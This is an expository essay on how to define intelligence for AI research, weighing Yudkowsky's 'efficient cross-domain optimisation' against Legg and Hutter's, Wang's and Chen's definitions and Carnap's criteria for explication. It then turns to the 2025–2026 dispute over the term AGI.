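# Defining intelligence for AI research: imprecise working definitions and efficient cross-domain optimisation

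## What a definition of intelligence is for

When people call a person, an animal or a machine intelligent, they mean roughly that it can learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tested for intelligence since 1905, when Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in France, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have spent decades trying to build machines that have it. Neither group has settled on a definition. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one for both people and machines, "efficient cross-domain optimisation", which means roughly getting the results one wants on many different kinds of problem while using few resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded that works on the risks of advanced AI, adopted it as a working definition.

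People need a definition of intelligence when they make comparisons or forecasts. Anyone who says that crows are more intelligent than pigeons, or this year's program more intelligent than last year's, is ranking them on a scale, and a listener may fairly ask what the scale is. Forecasts of "human-level" AI raise the same question. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted three experts who questioned the concept. Pat Hayes, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, would not say when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. William Uther replied that the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy that the concept was not well formed.

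Hayes objected that machines already outdo people in some respects and fall short in others, so intelligence has no single level. Uther likewise complained that the question treated intelligence as one-dimensional. If they are right, a more precise definition will not help much. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, answered the same question by replacing "human-level" with the ability to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. This let him estimate a 10% chance of machines doing so by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. People can still disagree about how to count jobs, but his criterion leaves much less to dispute than "human-level" does.

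### Definition, measure and test

A definition states what intelligence is, a measure puts it on a scale, and a test is a procedure for estimating where a particular person or machine falls on that scale. People often confuse the three, but Binet's work shows how they differ. He defined intelligence as judgement, or the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) describes his test as 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and naming parts of the body. His measure compared each child's raw score with the scores of other children of the same age. William Stern later turned this comparison into the intelligence quotient, or IQ, in which a child of ten who performs like a normal child of twelve scores 12/10 × 100 = 120.

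Each of these can fail independently of the others. Modern IQ scores place a person relative to a group whose average is set at 100, which works well enough for people. Legg and Hutter reject this relative scale for machines, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that the scale is parochial. He imagines the Wright brothers designing their aircraft with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

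Psychologists want an intelligence test to give the same person about the same score each time, to be free of bias from the tester or the culture, and to predict something beyond the test, such as later success at school. Predictive power is hard to check in animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring counted as success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Experimenters also cannot explain a puzzle to a rat, so they usually reward the right behaviour with food. If the rat fails, it is hard to tell whether it cannot solve the puzzle or has not worked out what the puzzle is.

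A test of intelligence can also exist without a definition behind it, and AI has long had many such tests. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) survey procedures based on text compression, competitive games and batteries of human mental tests. They observe that few researchers know of any alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from a human. Yudkowsky thinks the Turing test confuses form with function. Knowing that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. His own definition lacks a usable test, since he admits that nobody can calculate the quantity it describes for any real-world problem, only approximate it. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to rank two actual systems, but a smaller one for someone who mainly wants to know what the ranking would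 be about.

### Reports, stipulations, operational and working definitions

Definitions also differ in what makes them good. A dictionary definition reports usage, so whether the *American Heritage Dictionary* is right to define intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge" depends on whether English speakers use the word that way. Such a report is of little use when speakers disagree, as they do over whether a chess program is intelligent.

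In a stipulative definition, an author declares what a word will mean from that point on. Such a definition can be useless, or so far from ordinary usage that it misleads, even though it cannot be false. Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind on his own proposal, namely that a definition should not count something as highly intelligent if it could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

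An operational definition ties the word to a procedure. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a famous example in 1923, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", and Nilsson's 80% of jobs is another. Running the procedure settles whether something counts as intelligent, but anyone who revises the test has, strictly speaking, changed what the word means. Boring's definition is more serious than it looks. Legg and Hutter point out that if intelligence is a general ability that shows itself only indirectly, in many kinds of performance, then the abstract problems on a test may be the most concrete way available to measure it.

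A working definition is one that researchers adopt so that they can get on with their work, expecting to revise it later. They may revise it into what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a more exact concept that replaces a vague one in scientific use. The term describes a definition's status rather than its content, so a stipulative or operational definition can also be a working definition. Muehlhauser, who argues that research can begin from imprecise terms, offers what he calls an "operational" definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. By the end of the essay he calls it a working definition that is still imprecise, which is a better label because he gives no procedure for measuring either quantity.

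### Agents, goals and bits

Most definitions of intelligence that AI researchers have proposed share a small vocabulary. Legg and Hutter's example of a coin game introduces it. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether they will show no heads, one or two. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats.

The player is the *agent*, meaning any system that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with: the coins, the person tossing them, and the rule that decides who gets paid. The player's *goal* is to win money. Legg and Hutter include goals because an agent without any might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

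A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes and the chance of each. For two fair coins, the chance is 1/4 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 1/4 for two, so a player guessing the number of heads does best by guessing "one" every time. If the coins are bent and each lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses, and a player who notices this will switch to guessing "two".

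Suppose the game now runs for ten rounds, so the player ends with between $0 and $10. A *preference ordering* ranks those totals from worse to better, here by amount, but doesn't show how much better one is than another. If the player needs $5 for the bus home, going from $4 to $5 matters far more than going from $8 to $9. A *utility function* captures this by giving each total a number, with larger gaps where the difference matters more. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. A score of 40 on one agent's scale therefore can't be compared with a score of 20 on another's, which is why Yudkowsky refuses to equate intelligence with the average utility an agent achieves.

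The last term is the *bit*, which counts halvings of probability. An outcome with probability 1/2 has one bit, an outcome with probability 1/4 has two, and in general an outcome with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits. With fair coins, a player who always guesses "one" wins half the rounds on average, so winning ten rounds out of ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024, or ten bits. A player who guesses at random wins only a third of the rounds on average, so the same result has a probability of 1 in 59,049, or nearly 16 bits.

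A measurement of optimisation in bits is meaningless without a specified distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes a default distribution in its framework, alongside the available actions, the outcomes and the agent's preferences. This distribution describes what to expect if the agent does not act. Yudkowsky had used bits in this way in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to express how small a target an agent hits. In his simplest case, a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right position counts as one bit of optimisation, regardless of the stakes.

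### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to find out how far existing definitions disagree. It gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence, in which intelligence is a measure of how able an agent is to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

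The sentence is a good one, and much of the later discussion starts from it. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions is less convincing as evidence that the experts agreed all along. They did not score the definitions against a list of features, and *Universal Intelligence* derives the same sentence from just ten definitions, chosen because they seemed to take a similar perspective. The sentence's vocabulary is also closer to that of AI researchers. The word "goal" appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. Fourteen of the dictionary and group definitions mention learning or acquiring knowledge, which the sentence leaves out.

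Legg and Hutter answer that learning, reasoning and planning enable an agent to succeed in many environments, so their definition covers these abilities implicitly, while leaving room for abilities that humans lack. They give the same reply to a statement signed by 52 experts, which defines intelligence as a very general mental capability and then lists its components. They think other definitions rely on terms that themselves need defining. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" leaves abstract thinking to be defined, and if intelligence includes "knowledge possessed", as V. A. C. Henmon had it, a library might count as intelligent. Yudkowsky dismisses all 53 definitions from outside AI as explaining one human faculty by naming others. This is true of many of them, but W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems" would also fit a crow or a robot.

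At least one disagreement among the collected definitions can't be resolved by charitable rewording. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that standard, a young child who can do little but learns fast may be at least as intelligent as an adult. If intelligence is instead measured by what each can accomplish today, the adult is clearly more intelligent. Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience, and solving it eventually may only show patience, since trying a vast number of solutions often works. That leaves adapting as quickly as the problem allows as the sign of intelligence. The definitions also differ on whether they include efficiency. Five of the AI researchers' definitions mention speed or limited resources, including Ray Kurzweil's, which Yudkowsky lists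 among those close to his own. Legg and Hutter's definition mentions neither.

Researchers are still proposing new definitions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats every form of intelligence as a way of generating new examples of a concept from given ones, and presents Legg and Hutter's idea as one facet of that. But four approaches cover most of the dispute. Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation is the ability to steer outcomes towards one's preferences in many domains while using few resources. A domain is a class of problems with shared structure, such as chess or dam building. Universal intelligence, the formal version of Legg and Hutter's sentence, adds up the reward an agent can expect across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Psychometric definitions identify intelligence with what mental tests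 measure, usually the *g* factor, a common factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly across many different tests. Skill-acquisition efficiency, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019, is closest to Woodrow's definition. It measures how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it starts with.

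## Why imprecise working definitions can help research, and when they do not

Muehlhauser knew that "efficient cross-domain optimisation" was an imprecise definition, and he began his 2013 essay by arguing that this need not matter yet. He reasoned that researchers usually arrive at precise definitions late and that they make progress in the meantime, so people can discuss advanced AI seriously before they agree on exactly what it is. But he added that a term is useless if it carries no information.

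MIRI's essay relies on the word of experienced people for the first premise. Bertrand Russell held that people cannot start with anything precise and have to achieve precision as they go along. The physicist Milan Ćirković wrote that formal definitions usually come at the end of the original research in a field. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared his refusal to define terms early to a sculptor roughing out a block of marble.

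The second premise depends on examples, and Muehlhauser's are all successes. He leaves out vague concepts that researchers used for decades and then gave up, such as phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. His examples can therefore show that research doesn't need precision at the start, but not how often research that starts with a vague concept succeeds.

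### Numbers and the square root of minus one

Ćirković's example is the concept of number. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about numbers for more than two thousand years before they defined the concept in the modern sense, which they did only in the twentieth century, once they had axiomatic set theory. In the usual version of that definition, zero is the empty set and each later whole number is the set of all the whole numbers before it.

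They did have a definition, though. Euclid called a number a multitude composed of units, which excluded 1, zero and negative numbers, and his successors extended the concept as needed. Number is therefore a good example of a working definition that its users kept revising, but a weaker example of a vague one, because everyone who used Euclid's whole numbers agreed on how to multiply them and on whether a given one was prime.

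Muehlhauser takes a second example from W. W. Sawyer, who wrote in 1943 that mathematicians first used √−1 without knowing what it could mean, because it shortened their work and gave correct results. The equation *x*³ = 15*x* + 4 shows how. One solution is 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. But the standard sixteenth-century formula for such equations gives

*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

which contains the square root of a negative number. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as an ordinary quantity whose square happens to be −1. He worked out that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + 11√−1, which is the same as 2 + √−121. The two cube roots are therefore 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and they add up to 4. Mathematicians had no satisfying account of what √−1 was until around 1800, when Caspar Wessel and others represented such numbers as points on a plane.

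Here too, the rules for using the symbol were exact long before anyone could explain what it stood for. A mathematician who broke the rules got a wrong answer and could find the mistake. By contrast, most people have some idea of what they mean by "intelligence", but two researchers who disagree about whether a chess program is intelligent can't calculate which of them is wrong. The mathematical examples support Muehlhauser only where researchers can catch their errors without a precise definition.

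### Self-driving cars

Muehlhauser's third example, the self-driving car, is closer to AI. People have talked about such cars since the 1930s, and Muehlhauser asks which of a series of machines would count as one. One candidate is a car that follows a cable buried in the road. A modified 1955 Studebaker could detect obstacles with sound waves and brake for them, but someone had to program every turn in advance. In the 1980s a van called VaMoRs steered by computer vision but was not ready for public roads. In 2005 several vehicles finished a 132-mile off-road race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with only the GPS coordinates of the route to guide them. The winners of DARPA's 2007 race had to obey traffic laws and avoid other cars. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, though snow and difficult merges still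 gave them trouble. Nobody settled which of these was the first true self-driving car, but that doesn't seem to have held the engineers back.

Vague terms can also mislead readers, as one item on Muehlhauser's list shows. He describes the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 as fully autonomous for 98.2% of the trip, but the computer only steered, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers on board worked the accelerator and the brake. Although the percentage is exact, a reader who takes "autonomous" literally will think the car did much more than it did.

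A stronger objection is that the engineers had precise measures all along. Muehlhauser grants this in a footnote, mentioning accident rates, speed, how much of the time a car ran unassisted and how often it got stuck. Similarly, the organisers of the DARPA races set a course and a time limit and barred human control, without needing a theory of what a self-driving car is. In 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles, and a year later five vehicles finished.

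The example could therefore show that a vague concept is enough, or that good measures can replace a definition. The second reading fits the history better, but the vague concept still mattered. Engineers counted a lower accident rate as progress because they already knew roughly what they wanted, a car that takes people where they are going without a driver and without crashing. That rough idea was enough to choose the measures, which engineers could then use to settle most arguments.

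Muehlhauser thinks AI is in the same position, with plenty of precise measures, although he admits that it is hard to know how much each contributes towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). This concession is larger than he suggests, because driving is one familiar job, so people can weigh speed against safety and reach a fairly stable judgement of a car. In AI, someone has to decide how much a gain in chess counts against a gain in translation, and much of the reason people want a definition of intelligence is to help them decide this.

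More precise terms for cars arrived about half a year after the essay. In January 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it drives by itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for, and a Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. On this scale the 1995 Navlab reaches only Level 1. Later editions of the standard advise against the term "self-driving" because people mean different things by it. Precision came late, as Muehlhauser would expect, but engineers achieved it by replacing the vague term instead of defining it more precisely.

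### Carnap's explication

Carnap worked out how to judge such replacements, or explications, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the old concept the *explicandum* and the new one the *explicatum*. Because the old concept is vague, nobody can prove that the new one is right. People can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and more so than its rivals.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, sets out Carnap's four criteria:

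- **Similarity.** People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allows considerable differences.
- **Exactness.** The new concept needs rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** Scientists should be able to state many general laws with it, or, in logic, many theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap ranks this last and uses it mainly to choose between concepts that do equally well otherwise.

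Carnap's example is the word "fish". In its older sense it covered most animals that live in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls *piscis*, that excludes mammals. The new concept is less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because there is much more to say about all pisces (nearly all of them breathe through gills, for instance) than about everything the older word covered.

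Carnap also distinguished three kinds of scientific concept. Classificatory concepts sort things into groups, such as fish and non-fish. Comparative concepts, such as "warmer", put things in order, and quantitative concepts, such as temperature, give them numbers. He thought that quantitative concepts are usually the most fruitful and classificatory ones the least. Whether a system "is AGI" is a classificatory question. However, Carnap also noted that some psychologists had defined a quantity exactly, by describing a test for it, and then abandoned it when they found no laws connecting it to anything else. A definition of intelligence could be exact and fail in the same way.

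### How temperature became precise

The history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how a loose concept can pass through all these stages. People began with sensations of hot and cold, which are often misleading. After someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. In the seventeenth century, experimenters used thermoscopes, instruments in which air or a liquid expanded with heat. Thermoscopes had no dependable scale, but experimenters could use them to rank things from colder to warmer more consistently than they could by touch.

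Experimenters needed fixed points to turn an ordering of temperatures into a numerical scale, but they found that even the boiling point of water varied with the air pressure and the vessel. They also needed a fluid that expands evenly as the temperature rises. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both ends of a scale disagreed in the middle, and the obvious test of which fluid expanded evenly required a thermometer that was already accurate.

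In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

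The history of thermometry supports Muehlhauser more strongly than his own examples do, because it began with a vague notion of "hot". But the experimenters' instruments agreed in most cases, so they could treat the remaining disagreements as errors to track down. Researchers on intelligence can't assume they have that advantage. If mercury thermometers had shown a kettle to be hotter than a snowdrift and alcohol thermometers had shown the opposite, it is hard to see how the experimenters could have begun.

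### Carnap's criteria applied to intelligence

The AI researcher Pei Wang, who applied Carnap's criteria to the definition of intelligence, agrees with much of Muehlhauser's case in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Researchers can't suspend their work until everyone accepts a definition, and physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually. But Wang argues that anyone who claims to be doing AI has a working definition. Even researchers who call the discussion a waste of time reveal one when they choose goals and tests. People on the same project can hold different definitions without noticing and make incompatible design decisions, a problem no technical solution will fix.

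Wang turns each of Carnap's criteria into a test:

- **Similarity.** The definition must apply to an ordinary human being. It must not rule out animals, machines or extraterrestrials by making intelligence depend on being human, and it must not be so broad that it takes in a program that merely sorts a list.
- **Exactness.** It should not rest on words such as "thinking" or "mind", which are as hard to define as intelligence. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should give some guidance on how to determine the degree.
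- **Fruitfulness.** It should give researchers a goal, and tell them which features of the human mind they need to reproduce and which they can ignore.
- **Simplicity.** It should pick out a few essential features from which many others follow, because a simpler concept is easier to use.

MIRI's working definition does well on similarity because it covers both people and machines, and its requirement of many domains excludes the sorting program. It does badly on exactness. A researcher could reasonably accept that weakness for the definition's other strengths, and Wang accepts such trade-offs. The final choice is something like a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights, so two people can accept all four tests and still prefer different definitions. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In a survey that Chen cites, 56% of the experts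 who responded agreed with this definition, the highest share for any of the nine offered.

Chen applied the four criteria to six definitions, looking for one that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines.

| Intelligence as | Points in its favour, according to Chen | Main faults, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Exact wording, long usefulness in psychology | Leaves out infants and animals; a machine's score may not carry over to other tasks |
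| Solving complex problems | Simple, close to current practice in AI | "Complex" means different things for different people and machines |
| Maximising reward | Simple, fruitful in machine learning | Favours greedy agents; nobody can compare a person's rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to many environments | Simple, popular among experts | Takes in viruses and tardigrades; nobody can test every environment |
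| Learning efficiently | Testable, directs attention to better design | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting accurately | Simple, easy to test | Takes in weather-forecasting systems; ignores what an agent does with its predictions |

Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six and extends it, defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

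Some of these verdicts are easy to dispute. The charge of greed comes from the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more sweets if they waited, so a measure of total reward would rank a child who waited higher. Chen replies that a tester couldn't tell foresight from luck, but repeating the test with different delays and rewards would largely distinguish them. Chen also criticises learning efficiency for assuming unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's version accounts for how much experience each system has had.

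Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for a quantity and whether the results hold up outside the test, whereas Carnap asked whether the concept appears in general laws. By Carnap's standard, the IQ definition might be more fruitful, at least for people, because psychologists have connected test scores with school performance and much else. Carnap's criteria help to show where two people disagree, but they leave a lot of room for judgement.

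### The dispute over "AGI"

The argument over "AGI" in 2025 and 2026 is the best current test of Muehlhauser's position, because he was defending that term. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks its vagueness was once harmless. People coined the term in the early 2000s to contrast general systems with narrow ones, such as programs that filter spam or recognise zip codes. No system then came close to meeting any definition of AGI, so a vague term was enough to indicate the general direction. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts and argues that today's best systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'.

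Fewer people expected trouble earlier, she explains, because an AI that improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, might have met all the definitions at about the same time. AI's abilities turned out to be very uneven. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others put it a decade or more away. Researchers studying temperature could rely on their thermometers agreeing about most cases, but AGI researchers can no longer rely on their definitions agreeing about the systems they most want to classify.

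In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a ranking of capabilities, on cognitive test profiles and on learning efficiency, and economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it. Newer systems might also pass more of the tests, but the definitions would still measure different quantities, so a system can be far ahead on one and behind on another.

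Imprecise working definitions make it easy for people to talk past one another. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects four opinions about language models. Some researchers saw GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI, and Geoffrey Hinton believes such models understand language as people do. Yann LeCun ranks current AI below a house cat because it plans and reasons poorly, and a critic objects to how inefficient the models are. These people are judging performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency respectively, so all of them could be right. Carnap found something similar in disputes about probability. Some people used the word to mean how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others used it to mean how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no single concept could replace both.

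Even the phrase "human-level" has this problem. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes thinking as well as people do from thinking the way they do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans are a poor yardstick in any case, because they differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

When a definition is vague and no criterion was written down in advance, it is also hard to tell whether someone who revises a test after a machine passes it is being honest or making an excuse. There can be good reasons to revise a test. Legg and Hutter observe that people once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that computers later came to play chess well largely through brute-force search. They expect the concept of intelligence to keep changing as technology advances. Both sides of the AGI dispute accuse people of shifting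 the standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that some people now treat high benchmark scores as AGI and drop the generality that was central to the original idea. The writer Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, thinks that AGI has obviously arrived and that people in the industry are strangely reluctant to admit it and propose new terms and thresholds instead.

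Some of the people choosing the thresholds also have money at stake. OpenAI's public definition of AGI refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but reporters found in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a different test, which was whether AI systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite this case among their reasons for organising research around other goals. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the definitions that AI companies offer "political instruments". A definition can be sound even if the company offering it has an interest in it, but that company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether its product meets the definition.

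Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, in part, that leaving AGI undefined makes for bad science. Without a definition, no experiment can refute a claim of progress towards AGI, and researchers can decide what their results are evidence for after seeing them. Sharing a word also makes people think they share a goal, so they never discuss which goals are worth having. The paper recommends many specific goals instead of one grand one.

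Researchers could respond by defining AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, and they mention a proposal to grade AGI in levels, modelled on the standard for driving automation. But they think the words "intelligence" and "general" would attract hype however carefully anyone defined them. That may well be true, but it is an objection to the words' associations, not to vagueness. Their argument about bad science does concern vagueness, and it is convincing. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025) and calls AGI undefinable.

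Loose use of the term still has some merit. *Pathways to AGI* treats it as the name of a contested area of research, in which people disagree about definitions because they are looking for different kinds of intelligence and expect to reach them by different routes. If so, imposing one definition now would decide in advance some questions that research might answer. *Pathways to AGI* also finds that otherwise different research traditions keep returning to adaptation, learning, transfer between tasks and action in open environments. This overlap is enough for the term to meet Muehlhauser's test of carrying some information. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that disagreement over a concept can be useful. They give the example of privacy, where continuing argument has let the concept adapt to new technology.

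This defence works for the name of a research area, but a claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, needs a criterion. The criterion could be a practical outcome, as in Nilsson's 80% of jobs. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares "general intelligence" to phlogiston, an outdated concept that refers to nothing real. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) answers that the term belongs to economics. On that view, people could argue about how much work machines can do without first deciding what intelligence is.

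In 2007, Legg and Hutter found it remarkable that nobody had yet surveyed the definitions and tests of machine intelligence, and they insisted that a field can mature as a science only if it examines questions of definition and measurement meticulously. This is compatible with Muehlhauser's argument, which concerns how research starts. The disagreement is about when the starting period ends. Wang thinks the delay has already harmed AI, because its founders worked from vague ideas of intelligence and the field developed without agreement on its goals, its milestones or how to judge results. But the field also produced the systems that people are now arguing about, so the lack of definitions seems to have hurt AI less as engineering than as a science of intelligence.

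### When imprecision does little harm

A vague concept does the least harm when every reasonable definition of it leads to the same answer about the case at hand. In 2013, for example, people could tell that a spam filter was not AGI without defining AGI. Similarly, Toner thinks "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people in most or all ways, is just as fuzzy a term but still usable, because current systems are still far enough from it.

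Closer to the boundary, researchers can still work with an imprecise definition if they all accept the same measures of progress, as the engineers of self-driving cars did. They don't have to agree on a threshold, but they need to agree roughly on what they are trying to build. Otherwise each group can claim to be ahead by its own measure.

A vague term is not good enough when a contract, a law or a public announcement depends on whether a system qualifies. The people involved need a criterion written down before the result is known. Aguilera Briones would also have them ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who checks it and who may change it.

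For most other purposes, speakers only need to be able to say what they mean when asked. Toner suggests replacing "AGI" in forecasts with the specific development the speaker means, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. The same advice applies to "intelligence". MIRI's working definition can leave the details open when the subject is a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything, at lower cost. But if someone uses it to rank two current models, one better at mathematics and the other cheaper to run, they have to say how much each advantage counts.

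## Efficient cross-domain optimisation: the definition and the case for it

In October 2008 Yudkowsky said that "efficient cross-domain optimisation" was necessary and sufficient to convey the wisest meaning of "intelligence", a stronger claim than MIRI made for his definition five years later. If he was right, something is intelligent exactly when it optimises efficiently across domains. He was recommending a meaning rather than reporting how people talk, but a convincing example of something that has one property without the other would still count against him.

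In 2012 Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the phrase in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, but only "for our purposes", and they specified that the agent optimises the world according to its own preferences. A year later, in MIRI's essay, Muehlhauser called the concept imprecise but useful enough to serve as a working definition. Calling it a working definition is much safer, because a counterexample is then only a reason to revise it.

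By then Yudkowsky had also become more cautious. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he warned that the definition might not suit that paper's subject, which was whether machines that design better machines could set off a rapid series of improvements. He imagined early scientists asking why fire is hot. If asked what they meant by "fire", they should point to the bright, hot stuff coming out of a heap of sticks rather than answer "the release of phlogiston", which assumes a particular theory. Similarly, Yudkowsky could point to whatever it is in brains that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. "Efficient cross-domain optimisation" is his theory of what that is, and it could turn out to be as wrong as the phlogiston theory.

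The paper's definition starts with optimisation power, the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could steer a chessboard into winning positions while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Yudkowsky then adds breadth across domains, which Deep Blue lacked. Finally, he adds efficiency, because natural selection also optimises across many domains but is much slower and more wasteful than human engineers.

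He suggests that people talk about optimisation when they can predict where a process will end up but not how it will get there. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a foreign city can predict the destination but none of the turns. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing its moves. If they had been able to predict its exact moves, they would have been at least as good at chess as the machine.

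### The eight criteria

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for the definition in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he listed eight criteria. The first is that a definition should separate what a thing does from what it looks like. The Turing test fails this criterion, as would a test of flight that required a machine to pass for a bird. Muehlhauser agrees with the criterion because people mostly want to know whether an AI will work well enough to replace human workers or improve itself, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the AI is conscious or relies on brute-force calculation.

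Under criterion B, a definition should preferably measure intelligence rather than only classify things as "intelligent" or "not intelligent". Engineers could define flight as getting off the ground, but they need a measure of lift to work out how close a design is to flying. Criterion C rules out scales tied to humans, such as IQ, which Yudkowsky mocked with his pigeon-based "Fly-Q". Muehlhauser quotes James Albus, who wanted a definition to cover everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

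Criterion D is that a measure of intelligence should allow comparisons between agents that want different things. Average utility doesn't allow this, because different agents' utilities have no common scale. Criterion E is that an observer should be able to recognise intelligence without first assuming what the agent wants, or that it wants anything. The difficulty is that someone could claim a lottery machine wanted to draw 6, 39, 45, 46, 48 and 36, and achieved its goal against odds of millions to one by drawing them. Yudkowsky avoids this by treating such complicated desires as very improbable from the start, and simpler ones as more likely.

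Criterion F says that a definition of intelligence should give credit for creative shortcuts. A chess rating measures performance within the rules, but in real life a player could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand or shoot the opponent, and Yudkowsky wants his definition to count such moves as creative. Few psychologists would agree, since a candidate who steals the answers to a test hasn't shown the ability the test is meant to measure. But the criterion makes sense for anyone who wants to know what a powerful machine might do when nobody can make it follow the rules.

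Yudkowsky admits that his definition fails criterion G, which calls for an operational test. He says that G conflicts with D and F. The conflict arises because a test has rules that make a shortcut count as cheating, and it scores everyone by the same goal, whatever they actually want. He also thinks people can manage without an exact measurement. Nobody can calculate precisely how much a piece of evidence should change their beliefs about the real world, but programmers still write useful algorithms that approximate the calculation.

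Criterion H is a check on the definition's results. Something that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, should rank very highly, while something that couldn't even build a wooden wagon shouldn't rank highly.

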